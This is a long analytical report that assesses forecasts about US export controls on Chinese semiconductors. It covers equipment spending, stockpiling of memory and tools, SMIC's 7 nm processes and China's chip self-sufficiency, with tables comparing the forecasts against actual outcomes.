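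The capacity forecast cannot be checked because no government imposed the controls it assumed. The American rules of 2022 cover logic chips at 16 nm and below, so China could still buy most equipment for older nodes. The revenue forecast has not been properly tested for the same reason. Worldwide equipment sales rose 15% to $135.1 billion in 2025, according to SEMI (2026), the equipment makers' trade association, but China remained a major customer. In Allen's CSIS data, the three largest American toolmakers' sales grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is his estimate.

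Allen responded to the acceleration view in October 2022, in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. A month earlier, the US government had told Nvidia and AMD to stop selling their best AI chips to China. Critics objected that the lost sales would go to Chinese chip designers, who could use the money to catch up. Allen thought this reasoning was sound if the US banned only chip sales.

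He argued that the October rules blocked the workarounds. Chinese designers of advanced AI chips could no longer use foreign foundries, Chinese foundries could no longer buy advanced American machines, and Chinese toolmakers could no longer buy American components for their own machines. He thought Chinese companies might gain Nvidia's customers but would struggle to make chips as good as Nvidia's.

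Allen called the rules "a devastating blow" to China's makers of advanced chips and thought other Chinese companies were unlikely to join SMIC and YMTC in making such chips soon. He expected the gap between China and the frontier to grow each year, because the limits would stay fixed while technology elsewhere advanced. But he warned that China had been hoarding equipment and might turn to older kinds of chips.

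In a late 2024 CSIS paper on equipment makers, Allen distinguished China's desire to replace foreign machines from its ability to do so. He thought the controls of 2018 to 2020 increased the desire but still let Chinese toolmakers buy foreign parts and advice. By 2022, in his view, China's interest and its ability to make good use of more money were "already nearly maxed out". Later controls could therefore add little motivation, but they took away much of the foreign help.

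Allen's main evidence is that research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast before and after the controls began, and somewhat more slowly after 2021. He also points out that China built leading solar and electric car industries without American controls to provoke it. Tesla helped the car industry by training Chinese suppliers and workers who later served its competitors.

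Allen presents this as a plausible reading of the data, but he also suggests another, that the rush to buy foreign machines may have temporarily taken sales from Chinese toolmakers. His figures also leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which publish no accounts and may be investing heavily. If Chinese toolmakers did reach 35% of their home market in 2025, Chinese factories still had plenty of room to switch suppliers when he was writing.

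Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls at the White House and the State Department, adds that China has to catch up with competitors that keep improving. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview from autumn 2025, he grants that China is "great" at indigenizing but calls chips "the single hardest thing on earth for them to indigenize". When Chinese companies took over other industries, he says, their Western competitors were often weak or uninterested. In AI chips, they have to match Nvidia and TSMC, which have enormous resources, without access to the best chipmaking machines.

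McGuire compared Huawei's and Nvidia's announced plans. Nvidia's best chip was already about four times as powerful as Huawei's, and the plans implied that this gap would grow by a factor of six or seven in two years. Huawei's history supports his argument. According to McGuire, Huawei designed what was on paper the world's most powerful AI chip in 2019, and TSMC manufactured it. After the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC, Huawei made no AI chips until 2024, and the one it made then was substantially worse than Nvidia's.

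If the chokepoint view is right, China should advance mainly in older technology and stall where it needs machines it cannot buy. Its best AI chips should fall further behind the best foreign ones. But supporters usually attach a condition. David Feith, who defended the controls in Senate testimony in June 2026, said America's advantage would last only if American and allied policy preserved it. The condition is reasonable, but it makes the view hard to refute, because supporters can blame any Chinese success on loopholes or weak enforcement.

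### What economists expected

In the second half of 2025, the Clark Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked one panel of about 40 economists at leading American institutions about both views. *Chip War* reports the results, weighted by each economist's confidence. One statement was that export controls would "contribute substantially" to keeping the United States technologically dominant in the chip industry over the next ten years. On this statement, 57% were uncertain, and more disagreed than agreed.

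The other statement was that the controls would "substantially raise China's presence in the industry" over the same period. Of the panel, 5% strongly agreed, 58% agreed, 33% were uncertain and 4% disagreed. The panel therefore leaned towards the acceleration view, but neither statement can be settled until about 2035, and people may still disagree then about what counts as a substantial rise.

The economists' comments, published by the Clark Center, show how hard it was to separate the effect of the controls from what China would have done anyway. Anil Kashyap of the University of Chicago expected China to increase its presence regardless, which made it hard to attribute the increase to US policy. Aaron Edlin of Berkeley observed that controls raise both the cost of developing restricted technology and the reward for doing so, which leaves the net effect unclear.

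Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale was the only panelist who cited her own research on semiconductors. She used to doubt the controls, but that research had convinced her that they had slowed China down. If China ends up dominating the industry, she wrote, it will be "DESPITE the export controls, not because of them". Her view alone doesn't outweigh the rest of the panel's, but most of the other panelists were applying general economics to an industry they do not study.

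### Who gains from each forecast

Many of the people who made these predictions had something at stake. BCG's client represents companies that sell chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in autumn 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind" the United States in chipmaking, when he wanted to sell more chips there. McGuire explains in the ChinaTalk interview that once Washington bases what Nvidia may sell on how good Chinese chips are, Nvidia gains by exaggerating their quality. Howell, who wrote the CSIS papers on localization with two co-authors, is a trade lawyer who specialises in the semiconductor industry.

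On the other side, McGuire was defending a policy he had helped to make, and Khan and Flynn were forecasting the success of a policy they recommended. Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, paid for Allen's 2022 paper, and RAND paid for the later one. These grants are a weaker interest than Nvidia's sales. CSIS published strong statements of both views, so readers can't tell which view a paper supports from the fact that CSIS published it.

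A company's interest can also depend on its audience. ASML wants to sell more machines to China, so it has a reason to tell governments that controls do harm, but it has a reason to play down that harm when it talks to investors. In July 2024 its finance chief, Roger Dassen, told analysts that ASML forecasts its sales from world demand for wafers and that it "doesn't matter" which country makes them. His statement supports Khan and Flynn's argument about toolmakers' revenue, though he had good reason to reassure shareholders.

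McGuire believes that China's government promotes stories of Chinese breakthroughs to persuade the West that controls are futile. He also suspects that officials give Xi Jinping overly optimistic accounts of the industry. If he is right, some of the evidence for the acceleration view has passed through people with a reason to exaggerate it, and China's leaders may be acting on the same exaggerated reports.

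### More self-sufficient and further behind

Much of what the two views predict can happen at the same time. China can become more self-sufficient, meaning that Chinese suppliers meet a larger share of its needs, while also falling behind, meaning that the gap between Chinese and foreign technology grows.

Suppose, for example, that Chinese companies buy 100 AI chips a year, 40 Chinese and 60 American. If the United States blocks 40 of the American chips, Chinese chips make up 40 of the remaining 60, and China's self-sufficiency rises from 40% to 67%. But Chinese factories are making no more chips than before, and the country has 40% fewer to use.

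Something similar may be happening in reality, although Chinese output is growing too. The research firm TrendForce projected that Chinese suppliers would hold half of China's AI chip market in 2026, which the CSIS localization paper cites as a sign of progress. Chinese AI companies complained of a severe shortage that same year. A rising market share can therefore show that restrictions have helped China only if output is also rising, products are improving, or both.

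The more careful advocates on both sides accept part of the other side's case. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell write that, in the near term, the controls have kept China from making chips more advanced than the 7 nm node. Allen writes that controls have helped Chinese companies at some times and hindered them at others. He also thinks half-measures are the worst choice, because they provoke nearly as much Chinese investment as strict controls but deny China much less.

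### Where the views part

The deepest disagreement is about what holds Chinese toolmakers back. Controls help them if they mainly lack customers, because Chinese factories have to buy local machines, but hurt them if they mainly lack parts and experience. The answer may differ by type of machine. The gains in etching and deposition suggest that customers mattered there, while lithography, where ASML has the longest lead, is a better test of whether missing know-how can stop China.

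It is also unclear how much more China could still do when the controls arrived. Khan and Flynn found that by 2017 the national chip fund had spent at most $1 billion on equipment and materials, about 8% of its spending, so China could still have done much more at that time. Allen claims that the effort was nearly at its limit by 2022, after a second and larger round of funding, but he infers this from growth rates, and nobody has measured it directly.

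People also disagree about whether selling China more would slow its drive for self-sufficiency. If fear of controls created the demand for Chinese products, lifting the controls should win some customers back for American companies. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, predicts that Beijing would "pocket any export control relaxation" and go on replacing foreign technology. Some people on both sides now agree that the drive is irreversible. David Autor, an economist at MIT who told the Clark Center that the controls were strengthening China, wrote that "there's no turning back", and Allen reached the same conclusion. If they are right, the acceleration view may be correct about the past but a poor argument for lifting the controls today.

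Experts also disagree about whether China needs the best chips. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell think products "nearly as good" as foreign ones can win customers and pay for further research. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that developers can make up for weaker chips with more efficient software. McGuire replies that AI's demand for computing power is growing faster than China can raise production, so being second-best becomes a bigger disadvantage every year.

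The two sides tend to look at different periods. McGuire's comparison runs to 2027, while BCG's warning about Chinese leadership concerned the long term. According to Varas and Varadarajan, South Korea needed about 15 to 20 years to become a world leader in memory chips, and Taiwan took about as long in chip manufacturing. Both had access to foreign machines. The same span, starting from the ZTE ban of 2018, would end between 2033 and 2038.

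## Whether China would stockpile tools, memory and chips

Since 2019 Chinese companies have built up large stocks of foreign chips, memory and chipmaking equipment. Restrictions take full effect only once the companies have used up these stocks, so stockpiling delayed the effect and made many forecasts of what China would buy inaccurate.

### Why a threatened buyer buys early

A factory may stockpile machines even when it thinks a ban is unlikely. Buying a machine before it is needed is normally wasteful, because it ties up money and the machine ages in storage, but after a ban the factory may be unable to buy the machine at any price. Suppose that storing a $10 million machine for a year costs $1.5 million, and that lacking it would cost the factory $20 million in lost production. Buying early then pays if the chance of a ban within the year is above 7.5%.

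China may also stockpile against a ban that never comes. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, expected BIS to put it on the Entity List and bought several years' worth of tools in 2024. BIS had not listed the company as of September 2025.

Huawei gave later forecasters a clear example of stockpiling, because foreign factories could keep making chips for it for a year after its listing in May 2019. In his CSIS paper on equipment makers, Allen writes that Huawei acquired enough American chips to meet several years of demand before the US government closed the loopholes. The sample contains no dated forecast from 2019 or 2020 of how much Huawei would hoard, so no forecaster gets a verdict on that episode.

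### How gaps in the rules set the size of a stockpile

Buyers stockpile because they fear a ban, but how much they can stockpile depends on how long the goods stay on sale and how many the sellers can spare.

The clearest case of stockpiling is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). BIS announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 but didn't require full compliance until 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China between those dates, and 4.4 million at all other times. Samsung had HBM to spare because it had failed to break into the supply chain for Western AI chips. The buyers were ready because American officials and the press had been discussing the restriction for months.

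Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors needs eight stacks, so that one month's shipments could equip nearly 900,000 of them. Including other suppliers and routes, China obtained about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million processors. SemiAnalysis favours stricter controls and worked out these totals partly from company reports, so they are informed estimates that could be considerably wrong.

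China also obtained some memory after the ban. Patel and colleagues say that two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with HBM attached to chips that did not work. They believe this trade stopped after they exposed it in 2025, though other smuggling may have continued.

Chinese factories used the delay in allied controls to buy equipment. When the United States introduces a new equipment rule, Japan and the Netherlands often take six months to match it or never do, and the American rule usually exempts their toolmakers. In the meantime, Chinese factories place rush orders, for which Japanese toolmakers can charge more, while American toolmakers have to refuse them. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands controls re-exports as the United States does, so a restricted machine can also reach China through a third country.

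Huawei broke the controls to add to its stock, obtaining more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that TSMC was forbidden to make for it. Each 910C processor contains two dies, so this was enough for about 1.45 million. Patel and colleagues suspect that Huawei was also using shell companies to get networking chips from TSMC, and stockpiling those too.

### SEMI's forecasts of Chinese equipment spending

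The trade association SEMI forecasts China's spending on chipmaking equipment several times a year, so its record is easy to check. It publishes one measure of what chip factories spend on equipment for processing wafers and another of what toolmakers bill their customers. The second also includes machines for testing and packaging chips. For China in 2024, the two were almost the same, at $50 billion and $49.6 billion.

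In the table, the error is the difference between the forecast and the actual figure, as a percentage of the actual figure. Where SEMI forecast "more than" an amount, the error is calculated from that amount. The errors for the March 2023 forecast for 2023 and the March 2025 forecast for 2025 are approximate because those forecasts covered factory spending, while the actual figures are billings.

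| Year | Date of forecast | Forecast for China | Actual | Error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | March 2023 | About $16 billion | $36.6 billion | −56% | Wrong |
| 2023 | December 2023 | More than $30 billion | $36.6 billion | −18% | Right |
| 2024 | March 2023 | $16 billion | $50 billion | −68% | Wrong |
| 2024 | September 2023 | $20 billion | $50 billion | −60% | Wrong |
| 2024 | December 2023 | A mild fall | Up 35% | No figure given | Wrong |
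| 2024 | July 2024 | More than $35 billion | $49.6 billion | −29% | Right |
| 2024 | December 2024 | $49 billion | $49.6 billion | −1% | Right |
| 2025 | July and December 2024 | A fall | Down 0.5% | No figure given | Right, barely |
| 2025 | March 2025 | $38 billion, down 24% | $49.3 billion, down 0.5% | −23% | Partly right |
| 2026 | December 2024 | A rise | Up 7% in first quarter | | Unresolved |
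| 2026 | March 2025 | $36 billion | $11.0 billion in first quarter | | Unresolved |
| 2026 | December 2025 | A gradual fall begins | Up 7% in first quarter | | Unresolved |

For the years that have ended, every wrong SEMI forecast of Chinese spending was too low. The correct ones were either made very late or worded so loosely that they would have been hard to get wrong.

The first forecast, SEMI's *Global Fab Equipment Spending on Track for 2024 Recovery After 2023 Slowdown* (2023), expected American export controls to "limit the region's spending to US$16 billion". The controls did stop China from buying some machines, but they also gave Chinese factories a reason to hurry and buy everything still on sale, a much larger effect that the forecast missed. Six months later, SEMI's *2024 Global Fab Equipment Spending Recovery Expected After 2023 Slowdown* (2023) raised the forecast for 2024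 by only $4 billion and kept the same reasoning, though it added that Chinese companies would keep investing in older nodes.

The rush was clear by the end of that year. In July, SEMI (2023) had forecast worldwide equipment sales of $87.4 billion for 2023, and they came to $106.3 billion. In December, SEMI (2023) raised its estimate for wafer equipment, mainly because of China, but expected Chinese spending to dip in 2024 "after heavy investments in 2023", when in fact it rose by more than a third. EMSNow's *Global Total Semiconductor Equipment Sales Forecast to Reach Record $109 Billion*, a reprint of SEMI's July 2024 forecast, puts the dip in 2025. SEMI (2024) repeated that forecast in December, and in March 2025 it predicted a drop of a quarter in *Global Fab Equipment Investment Expected to Reach $110 Billion in 2025* (2025). Chinese spending fell only from $49.55 billion to $49.31 billion,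 according to the final count, which SEAJ (2026), the Japanese equipment makers' association, also published.

Simply assuming that spending would stay the same would have been more accurate. China spent $28.3 billion in 2022, according to SEMI (2023). In September 2023, a forecast of the same amount for 2024 would have been 43% too low, while SEMI's forecast was 60% too low. In March 2025, a forecast that spending would match the previous year's would have been almost exactly right.

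The world market does not explain these misses, although it may explain why the Foretell crowd's guess for China's equipment imports in 2021 was too low. China's spending on equipment rose by 29% in 2023, to $36.6 billion (EMSNow, *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Slip to $106.3 Billion in 2023*), while spending in the rest of the world fell by about 12%. In 2024 China's spending rose by another 35%, while the rest of the world's fell by 3%. In 2025 the AI boom lifted spending elsewhere by 27%, while China's was flat.

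The outcome for 2026 is not yet known. China spent $10.99 billion on equipment in the first quarter, 7% more than a year earlier but 16% less than in the previous quarter, according to TelecomLead's *Global Semiconductor Equipment Market Reaches Record $36.55 bn in Q1 2026*. For the forecast of $36 billion to come true, spending in the other three quarters would have to average $8.3 billion, compared with a quarterly average of $12.3 billion in 2025. The gradual decline that SEMI (2025) forecast more recently is still possible. By July, SEMI (2026) said growth would "moderate", which is consistent with almost any modest change. Worldwide sales reached a record $48.84 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026), but that total does not show how much China bought.

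### What toolmakers told their investors

Toolmakers know their own order books, so they should notice before outsiders do that a rush is ending. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and of ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition machines, told investors that Chinese chipmakers would probably soon buy less because they were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. Allen took this as confirmation that many machines had not yet been installed. A month later an executive at Lam Research described several years of "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers.

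That October, an executive at the Chinese branch of a foreign toolmaker predicted that China's equipment market would shrink by 5–10% in 2025. According to TrendForce, he cited the earlier rush and the idle machines in Chinese factories. The market did shrink, but only by 0.5%, so the prediction was partly right.

ASML's sales show how suddenly Chinese demand could change. The figures for 2023 come from Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026), the third-quarter 2025 figure from TrendForce's *ASML Sees Sharp 2026 China Sales Drop* (2025), and the last two from Caixin's *ASML’s China Sales Slump as Export Curbs Bite* (2026).

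| Quarter | China's share of ASML's sales |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 8% |
| Third quarter of 2023 | 46% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 42% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 36% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 19% |

News reports do not always make clear whether China's share refers to ASML's machine sales or to its total sales, which include servicing. In 2024, for example, China accounted for 36% of total sales, but 41% of machine sales according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*.

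The decline that ASML's chief executive had called likely in July 2024 came in 2025, but it was small. China's share of ASML's machine sales fell from 41% to the 33% that CGTN (2026) reports for 2025. But ASML's total machine sales grew by 12.4%, so its machine sales to China fell by only about a tenth. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* says the DUV business in China was "stronger than anticipated". ASML had the best information and still guessed too low. It may have been cautious on purpose, because investors react much worse when a company misses its guidance than when it beats it.

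In October 2025 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, was firmer. He expected sales to China in 2026 "to decline significantly" compared with 2024 and 2025, as SpaceDaily reported. China's 19% share in the first quarter of 2026 suggests a decline, but the forecast can't be judged until the full-year results are available. The drop in share also overstates the fall in sales, because ASML expects its total sales to rise from €28.3 billion in 2024 to €43–45 billion in 2026. If China's share stayed at 19% all year, ASML would sell about €8.4 billion there, compared with roughly €10.2 billion in 2024. That is a fall of less than a fifth, even though China's share would have almost halved.

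Shen Bo, the head of ASML China, says in Shanghai Municipal Government's *China crucial to ASML's global growth, executive says* (2025) that China's share was exceptionally high because ASML was working through a backlog of orders. He does not mention hoarding. The backlog explains when ASML delivered the machines, but not why Chinese customers had ordered so many. Fear of a ban could be part of the reason.

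### A rush that kept not ending

SEMI's forecasts of March and September 2023 left out early buying or gave it very little weight, although Allen had warned of Chinese hoarding in October 2022 and the Huawei case was well known. From December 2023 the toolmakers and their association knew that China was buying unusually heavily, but they kept wrongly predicting that the rush would end the following year.

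Their assumption makes sense if a factory stockpiles before a single ban and then stops ordering. But Allen points out that the US government had said since 2022 that it would update its controls every year. A factory that expects new controls each year has a reason to buy early each year, as long as useful machines remain on sale.

New buyers also appeared. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei, which bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022, spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024 and became the world's fourth-largest customer. Huawei wanted the machines for its own factories and took some apart to copy them. A forecast based on established chipmakers' known expansion plans could easily have missed this demand.

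Chinese toolmakers have also taken over some of the demand. *半导体设备企业三季报* (张, 2026), an October review of the toolmakers' results for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that AMEC, which makes etching machines, had more than 18 billion yuan of orders and was booking deliveries into the first half of 2027. Orders at ACM Research's Shanghai company were up 88% from a year earlier. ASML's sales to China can therefore fall while China's total spending stays high, so a forecaster who treats the two as the same will get one of them wrong.

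It is unclear how much of the spending was hoarding. China bought about $135 billion of equipment from 2023 to 2025, about $50 billion more than if it had kept spending at its 2022 rate. That extra $50 billion includes machines that went straight into new factories, and SEMI attributes the high spending of 2025 to continued investment in older nodes and some advanced production. Allen thinks early buying is the most likely explanation for the toolmakers' growth in China up to 2024. If he is right, spending should at some point drop well below normal while factories install the equipment they already have. No such drop had come by early 2026, so either the rush was still going on or more of the equipment was for immediate use than would be expected if China was hoarding.

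### How a stockpile distorts other scores

Most market statistics count a Huawei processor as a Chinese chip even if its die came from TSMC and its memory from Samsung. Patel and colleagues think Huawei would have made far fewer Ascend processors in 2024 and 2025 without the TSMC dies. An expert who said in 2023 that China could not make many AI chips on its own might therefore look wrong when judged by Huawei's sales, even if they were right about China's own factories.

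The memory stock is large compared with what China can make. Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would produce about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, so the 13 million foreign stacks equal six and a half years of production at that rate. While the stock lasts, Huawei's output depends mainly on how fast it chooses to use the stored memory. When the stock runs out, output can fall even though Chinese factories are getting better, and a forecast that extended the earlier trend would then be too high.

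It is hard to tell from outside when a stockpile runs out. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run short of foreign memory by the end of that year and to use up its TSMC dies by about June 2026. There are no public figures for Huawei's stocks, so neither prediction can be checked. One indirect sign that memory was scarce came in trade talks in 2025, when Chinese officials asked the United States to relax its HBM controls but, according to SemiAnalysis, did not ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines.

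Stockpiled machines distort the record more slowly, because using a machine does not use it up. A DUV machine that a Chinese factory bought in 2023 can print wafers for years if the factory has spare parts, which Chinese buyers also hoarded. Its output also comes late, because customers typically test a new machine for 3 to 24 months before accepting it, according to the Yicai review. Time in a warehouse adds to the delay. Chips made in Chinese factories in 2026 may depend heavily on foreign machines from the rush of 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence that China can do without such machines.

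Stockpiling can make export controls look less harmful to toolmakers at first and more harmful later. Toolmakers' sales to China were strong in 2023 and 2024, partly because customers were buying early, and this made the controls seem to cost the companies nothing. When China's share of ASML's sales dropped in 2026, Caixin presented the drop as a sign that the controls were starting to hurt, but some of it probably occurred because customers had bought ahead and needed less.

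A stricter test of China's own capacity would count only processors whose dies and memory both came from Chinese factories. Few of the Ascend processors that Huawei had made by September 2025 would pass it, because CXMT had not yet shipped much HBM.

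## How far Chinese factories would advance

Some forecasts concern the most advanced node that Chinese factories would reach. Others concern the share of China's chips that they would supply.

### Whether SMIC could make 7 nm chips without EUV

TSMC had reached 7 nm with DUV machines by 2018, so in 2020 there was good reason to think SMIC could do the same. Khan and Flynn wrote that year that Chinese factories without EUV would not get beyond 7 nm for the foreseeable future, which left open the possibility that they would reach 7 nm.

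The US government wanted to stop SMIC well short of that. It added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, and officials were to deny licences by default for any item "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below. According to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, the rule failed because hardly any machine is unique to those nodes, and chipmakers can sometimes reuse more than 90% of their 14 nm equipment for 10 nm and below. Suppliers pointed this out in their licence applications, and the Commerce Department approved licences worth nearly $42 billion for sales to SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021. The listing reliably blocked little except EUV machines, which SMIC did not need for 7 nm.

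SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by July 2022, and possibly a year earlier. The first ones were for mining cryptocurrency, and such chips are easier to make than phone processors because they lack dense on-chip memory. The processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, which went on sale on 29 August 2023, was much harder to make, with a 5G modem on the same die. SMIC made it with a second-generation 7 nm process called N+2, which it had been developing since at least early 2020, long before the October 2022 rules.

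The phone shocked Washington. A few weeks later, van Gerven wrote in *US finds no evidence that China can manufacture 7nm at scale* that it should not have surprised anyone, because DUV machines can reach 7 nm. Van Gerven had the benefit of hindsight, but Khan and Flynn's paper shows that the reasoning was available three years earlier.

In October 2022, Allen judged that the new rules would devastate China's makers of advanced chips. This was partly right. According to CSIS, YMTC had to give up plans for a 232-layer flash memory chip, perhaps only temporarily. SMIC, however, kept advancing.

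### How multipatterning works and why it costs yield

In a single exposure, a DUV machine can print lines about 80 nm apart, measured from centre to centre. SMIC's third-generation 7 nm process, N+3, needs some lines only 32 nm apart. SemiAnalysis cut open a Huawei processor made with N+3 to find out how SMIC does it. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, infer that SMIC makes the fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry current through each transistor, by doubling a printed pattern twice:

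1. The DUV machine prints lines 128 nm apart, which the factory turns into ridges of a temporary material.
2. A deposition machine coats the ridges with a thin film. An etching machine then removes the film everywhere except on the sides of the ridges, so that each ridge has a thin wall on either side.
3. The factory removes the ridges and keeps the walls. There are now twice as many lines, 64 nm apart.
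4. The factory coats and etches the walls in the same way, which doubles the lines again and leaves them 32 nm apart.
5. An etching machine cuts the pattern into the silicon. Further exposures mark the places where lines have to be interrupted.

Each extra step can ruin the chip. If the film is slightly too thick, the gaps between lines become uneven. In the finest wiring layer, which SMIC seems to make in the same way, the lines alternate between 21.5 and 24 nm in width. The additional exposures also have to line up almost perfectly with the existing pattern. If a process needs 100 extra steps and each ruins 0.5% of the chips, only 61% (0.995¹⁰⁰) of the chips that would otherwise have worked survive.

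Defects ruin a larger share of large chips than of small ones. If half of a factory's phone processors have no fatal defect, a chip five times as large will have none only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), because all five processor-sized areas must be free of them. Designers can raise the yield, the share of chips that are usable, by switching off faulty parts. *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026), by the Canadian chip analysis company TechInsights, predicted that N+3 would not be viable for data centre AI chips because of the effect of defects on large chips. No one can check this prediction yet without public yield figures.

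### Raimondo's "at scale"

On 19 September 2023, three weeks after the Mate 60 Pro appeared, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told a House committee that "we don’t have any evidence that they can manufacture 7-nanometer [chips] at scale" (Toh, *US says it has no evidence that Huawei can make advanced smartphones*). Five days earlier, Rubio (2023), then a US senator, had written to the Commerce Department that some analysts suspected "older, uneconomical processes" or stockpiled parts. CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip* took Raimondo's remark as confirmation that the controls were limiting production, but the lack of evidence so soon after the launch was weak support for that conclusion.

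Huawei announced in October 2026 that it had shipped more than 100 million products with its own Kirin processors since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. Huawei's figure does not separate the processors by node, but SMIC made the flagship ones with N+2 or N+3, and a stockpile from before the controls could hardly account for so many.

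Raimondo's statement cannot be checked as worded, because she described the evidence she had and did not define "at scale". If her listeners concluded that SMIC could not make 7 nm phone processors in large numbers, they were wrong. The Washington Examiner's *‘Upset’ Raimondo reassures Congress that China cannot build advanced chips ‘at scale’* (2023) interpreted "at scale" as enough for China to keep up with the United States. Her statement is easier to defend by that stricter standard, since 100 million products in three years is modest for a company that sold 240 million phones in 2019.

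Large shipments also do not prove good yields. Huawei's latest processors measure about 140 mm², so roughly 450 fit on a standard wafer. Even if half were defective, SMIC could make 100 million working processors in three years with about 12,000 wafers a month. The doubt about cost that Rubio relayed is therefore still unresolved.

Some expectations were probably too high. CSIS cites analysts close to Huawei's suppliers who said the company expected to sell 60 million phones in 2024, most or all of them with processors from SMIC. If all of them had SMIC processors, 2024 alone would account for more than half of the shipments Huawei reported for three years. This forecast also cannot be checked without annual figures.

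### 5 nm

Before Huawei released the Kirin 9030 in late 2025, industry observers speculated for months that SMIC might be making it at 5 nm. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that SMIC had used an improved 7 nm process, with features significantly larger than those of commercial 5 nm processes. Anyone who had predicted 5 nm was wrong, but TechInsights doesn't name them, so its finding can't be used to judge individual forecasters.

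STEEL Team and colleagues measured how many transistors SMIC's N+3 process fits on a square millimetre. They also estimated what SMIC's next two processes might achieve if the company made every plausible improvement that doesn't require EUV.

| Process | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|
| TSMC N6, an improved 7 nm process | 107.7 |
| SMIC N+3 | 113.4 |
| SMIC N+4 (hypothetical), about equal to TSMC's 5 nm | 137.8 |
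| SMIC N+5 (hypothetical), about equal to one version of Intel's newest process | 163.6 |

N+3 is an impressive result because TSMC uses EUV for several layers of N6, as Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (2026) points out. But density is only one measure of a process. The Kirin 9030 performs about as well as the best Android phones of three years earlier. Apple's low-power processor core is 20% faster at whole-number arithmetic than Huawei's best core, and it uses 1 watt compared with 4.5 for Huawei's. Part of the difference comes from the design of the cores, not the factory.

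STEEL Team and colleagues write only that SMIC "could" reach 5 nm density with N+4, so that forecast can't be checked. They expect the move to N+4 to take longer and cost more than the move from N+2 to N+3.

Two older forecasts have done well. Khan and Flynn forecast that Chinese factories would not get past 7 nm without EUV in "the foreseeable future." This still held in mid-2026, six years later, so the forecast was right if that phrase means at least that long. Allen's 2022 forecast that China would fall further behind the frontier was also right, at least measured in years. SMIC sold its first 7 nm chips three to four years after TSMC. TSMC was making 5 nm chips for Huawei and Apple by late 2020, and SMIC still had no equivalent process in June 2026, more than five years later.

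Future claims about 5 nm will be harder to score. Huawei says its Kirin 9050, announced in October 2026, has 53.5% more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor. The chip uses LogicFolding, Huawei's method of stacking layers of circuitry, which raises transistor density even if the factory's circuit features get no smaller. A forecaster who predicts that China will reach "5 nm" therefore needs to say whether stacked chips count.

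### The 70% target and the 19.4% forecast

China aimed to be 70% self-sufficient in chips by 2025 under its Made in China 2025 plan. In January 2021, the market research firm IC Insights forecast that factories in China would produce only 19.4% of the chips the country used in 2025, measured by value. IC Insights' *China Forecast to Fall Far Short* (2021) gives the share as 10.2% in 2010 and 15.9% in 2020.

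TechInsights' *McClean Report November 2025* (2025) provides figures to compare with IC Insights' 2021 forecast. It is a later edition of the report in which IC Insights published that forecast, and its 2025 figures are estimates from late in the year. The 2021 forecast of production comes from the text of the IC Insights announcement in Semiconductor Digest, and the market size is implied by that forecast.

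| China in 2025 | Forecast, January 2021 | Estimate, November 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made in China | $43.2 billion | $33.6 billion | +29% |
| Chips bought in China | $223 billion | $183 billion | +22% |
| Share made in China | 19.4% | 18.4% | +1 percentage point |

IC Insights forecast production's share of the market correctly, but largely because it overestimated both production and the market by a similar proportion. A much simpler method, extending the previous decade's trend, would have done slightly better. The share had risen by 5.7 percentage points in the ten years to 2020, and the same rate over the next five years would have brought it to 18.8%.

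Even the 30% figure in CSIS's localization paper, which does not define its measure, is far below 70%. The research firm Rhodium Group, which assessed the whole plan in May 2025, also found that China still depended heavily on foreign companies for cutting-edge chips.

### Whether foreign-owned factories count

IC Insights counted every chip made in China, including those from factories owned by foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. In 2020, factories in China made chips worth $22.7 billion, of which Chinese companies made $8.3 billion. China bought chips worth $143.4 billion that year.

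All factories in China: 22.7 ÷ 143.4 = 15.8%

Chinese-owned factories only: 8.3 ÷ 143.4 = 5.8%

IC Insights puts self-sufficiency at 15.9% for all factories in China, a figure probably calculated from unrounded amounts. Including the foreign-owned factories nearly triples China's self-sufficiency. Counting them makes sense for measuring where chips are made. But their owners must follow American rules, so these factories offer little protection to a blacklisted Chinese company, and a forecast of how China would cope with a cutoff should exclude them.

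IC Insights expected foreign companies to make more than half of the chips produced in China in 2025. If they made exactly half, Chinese-owned factories would have a share of about 9%.

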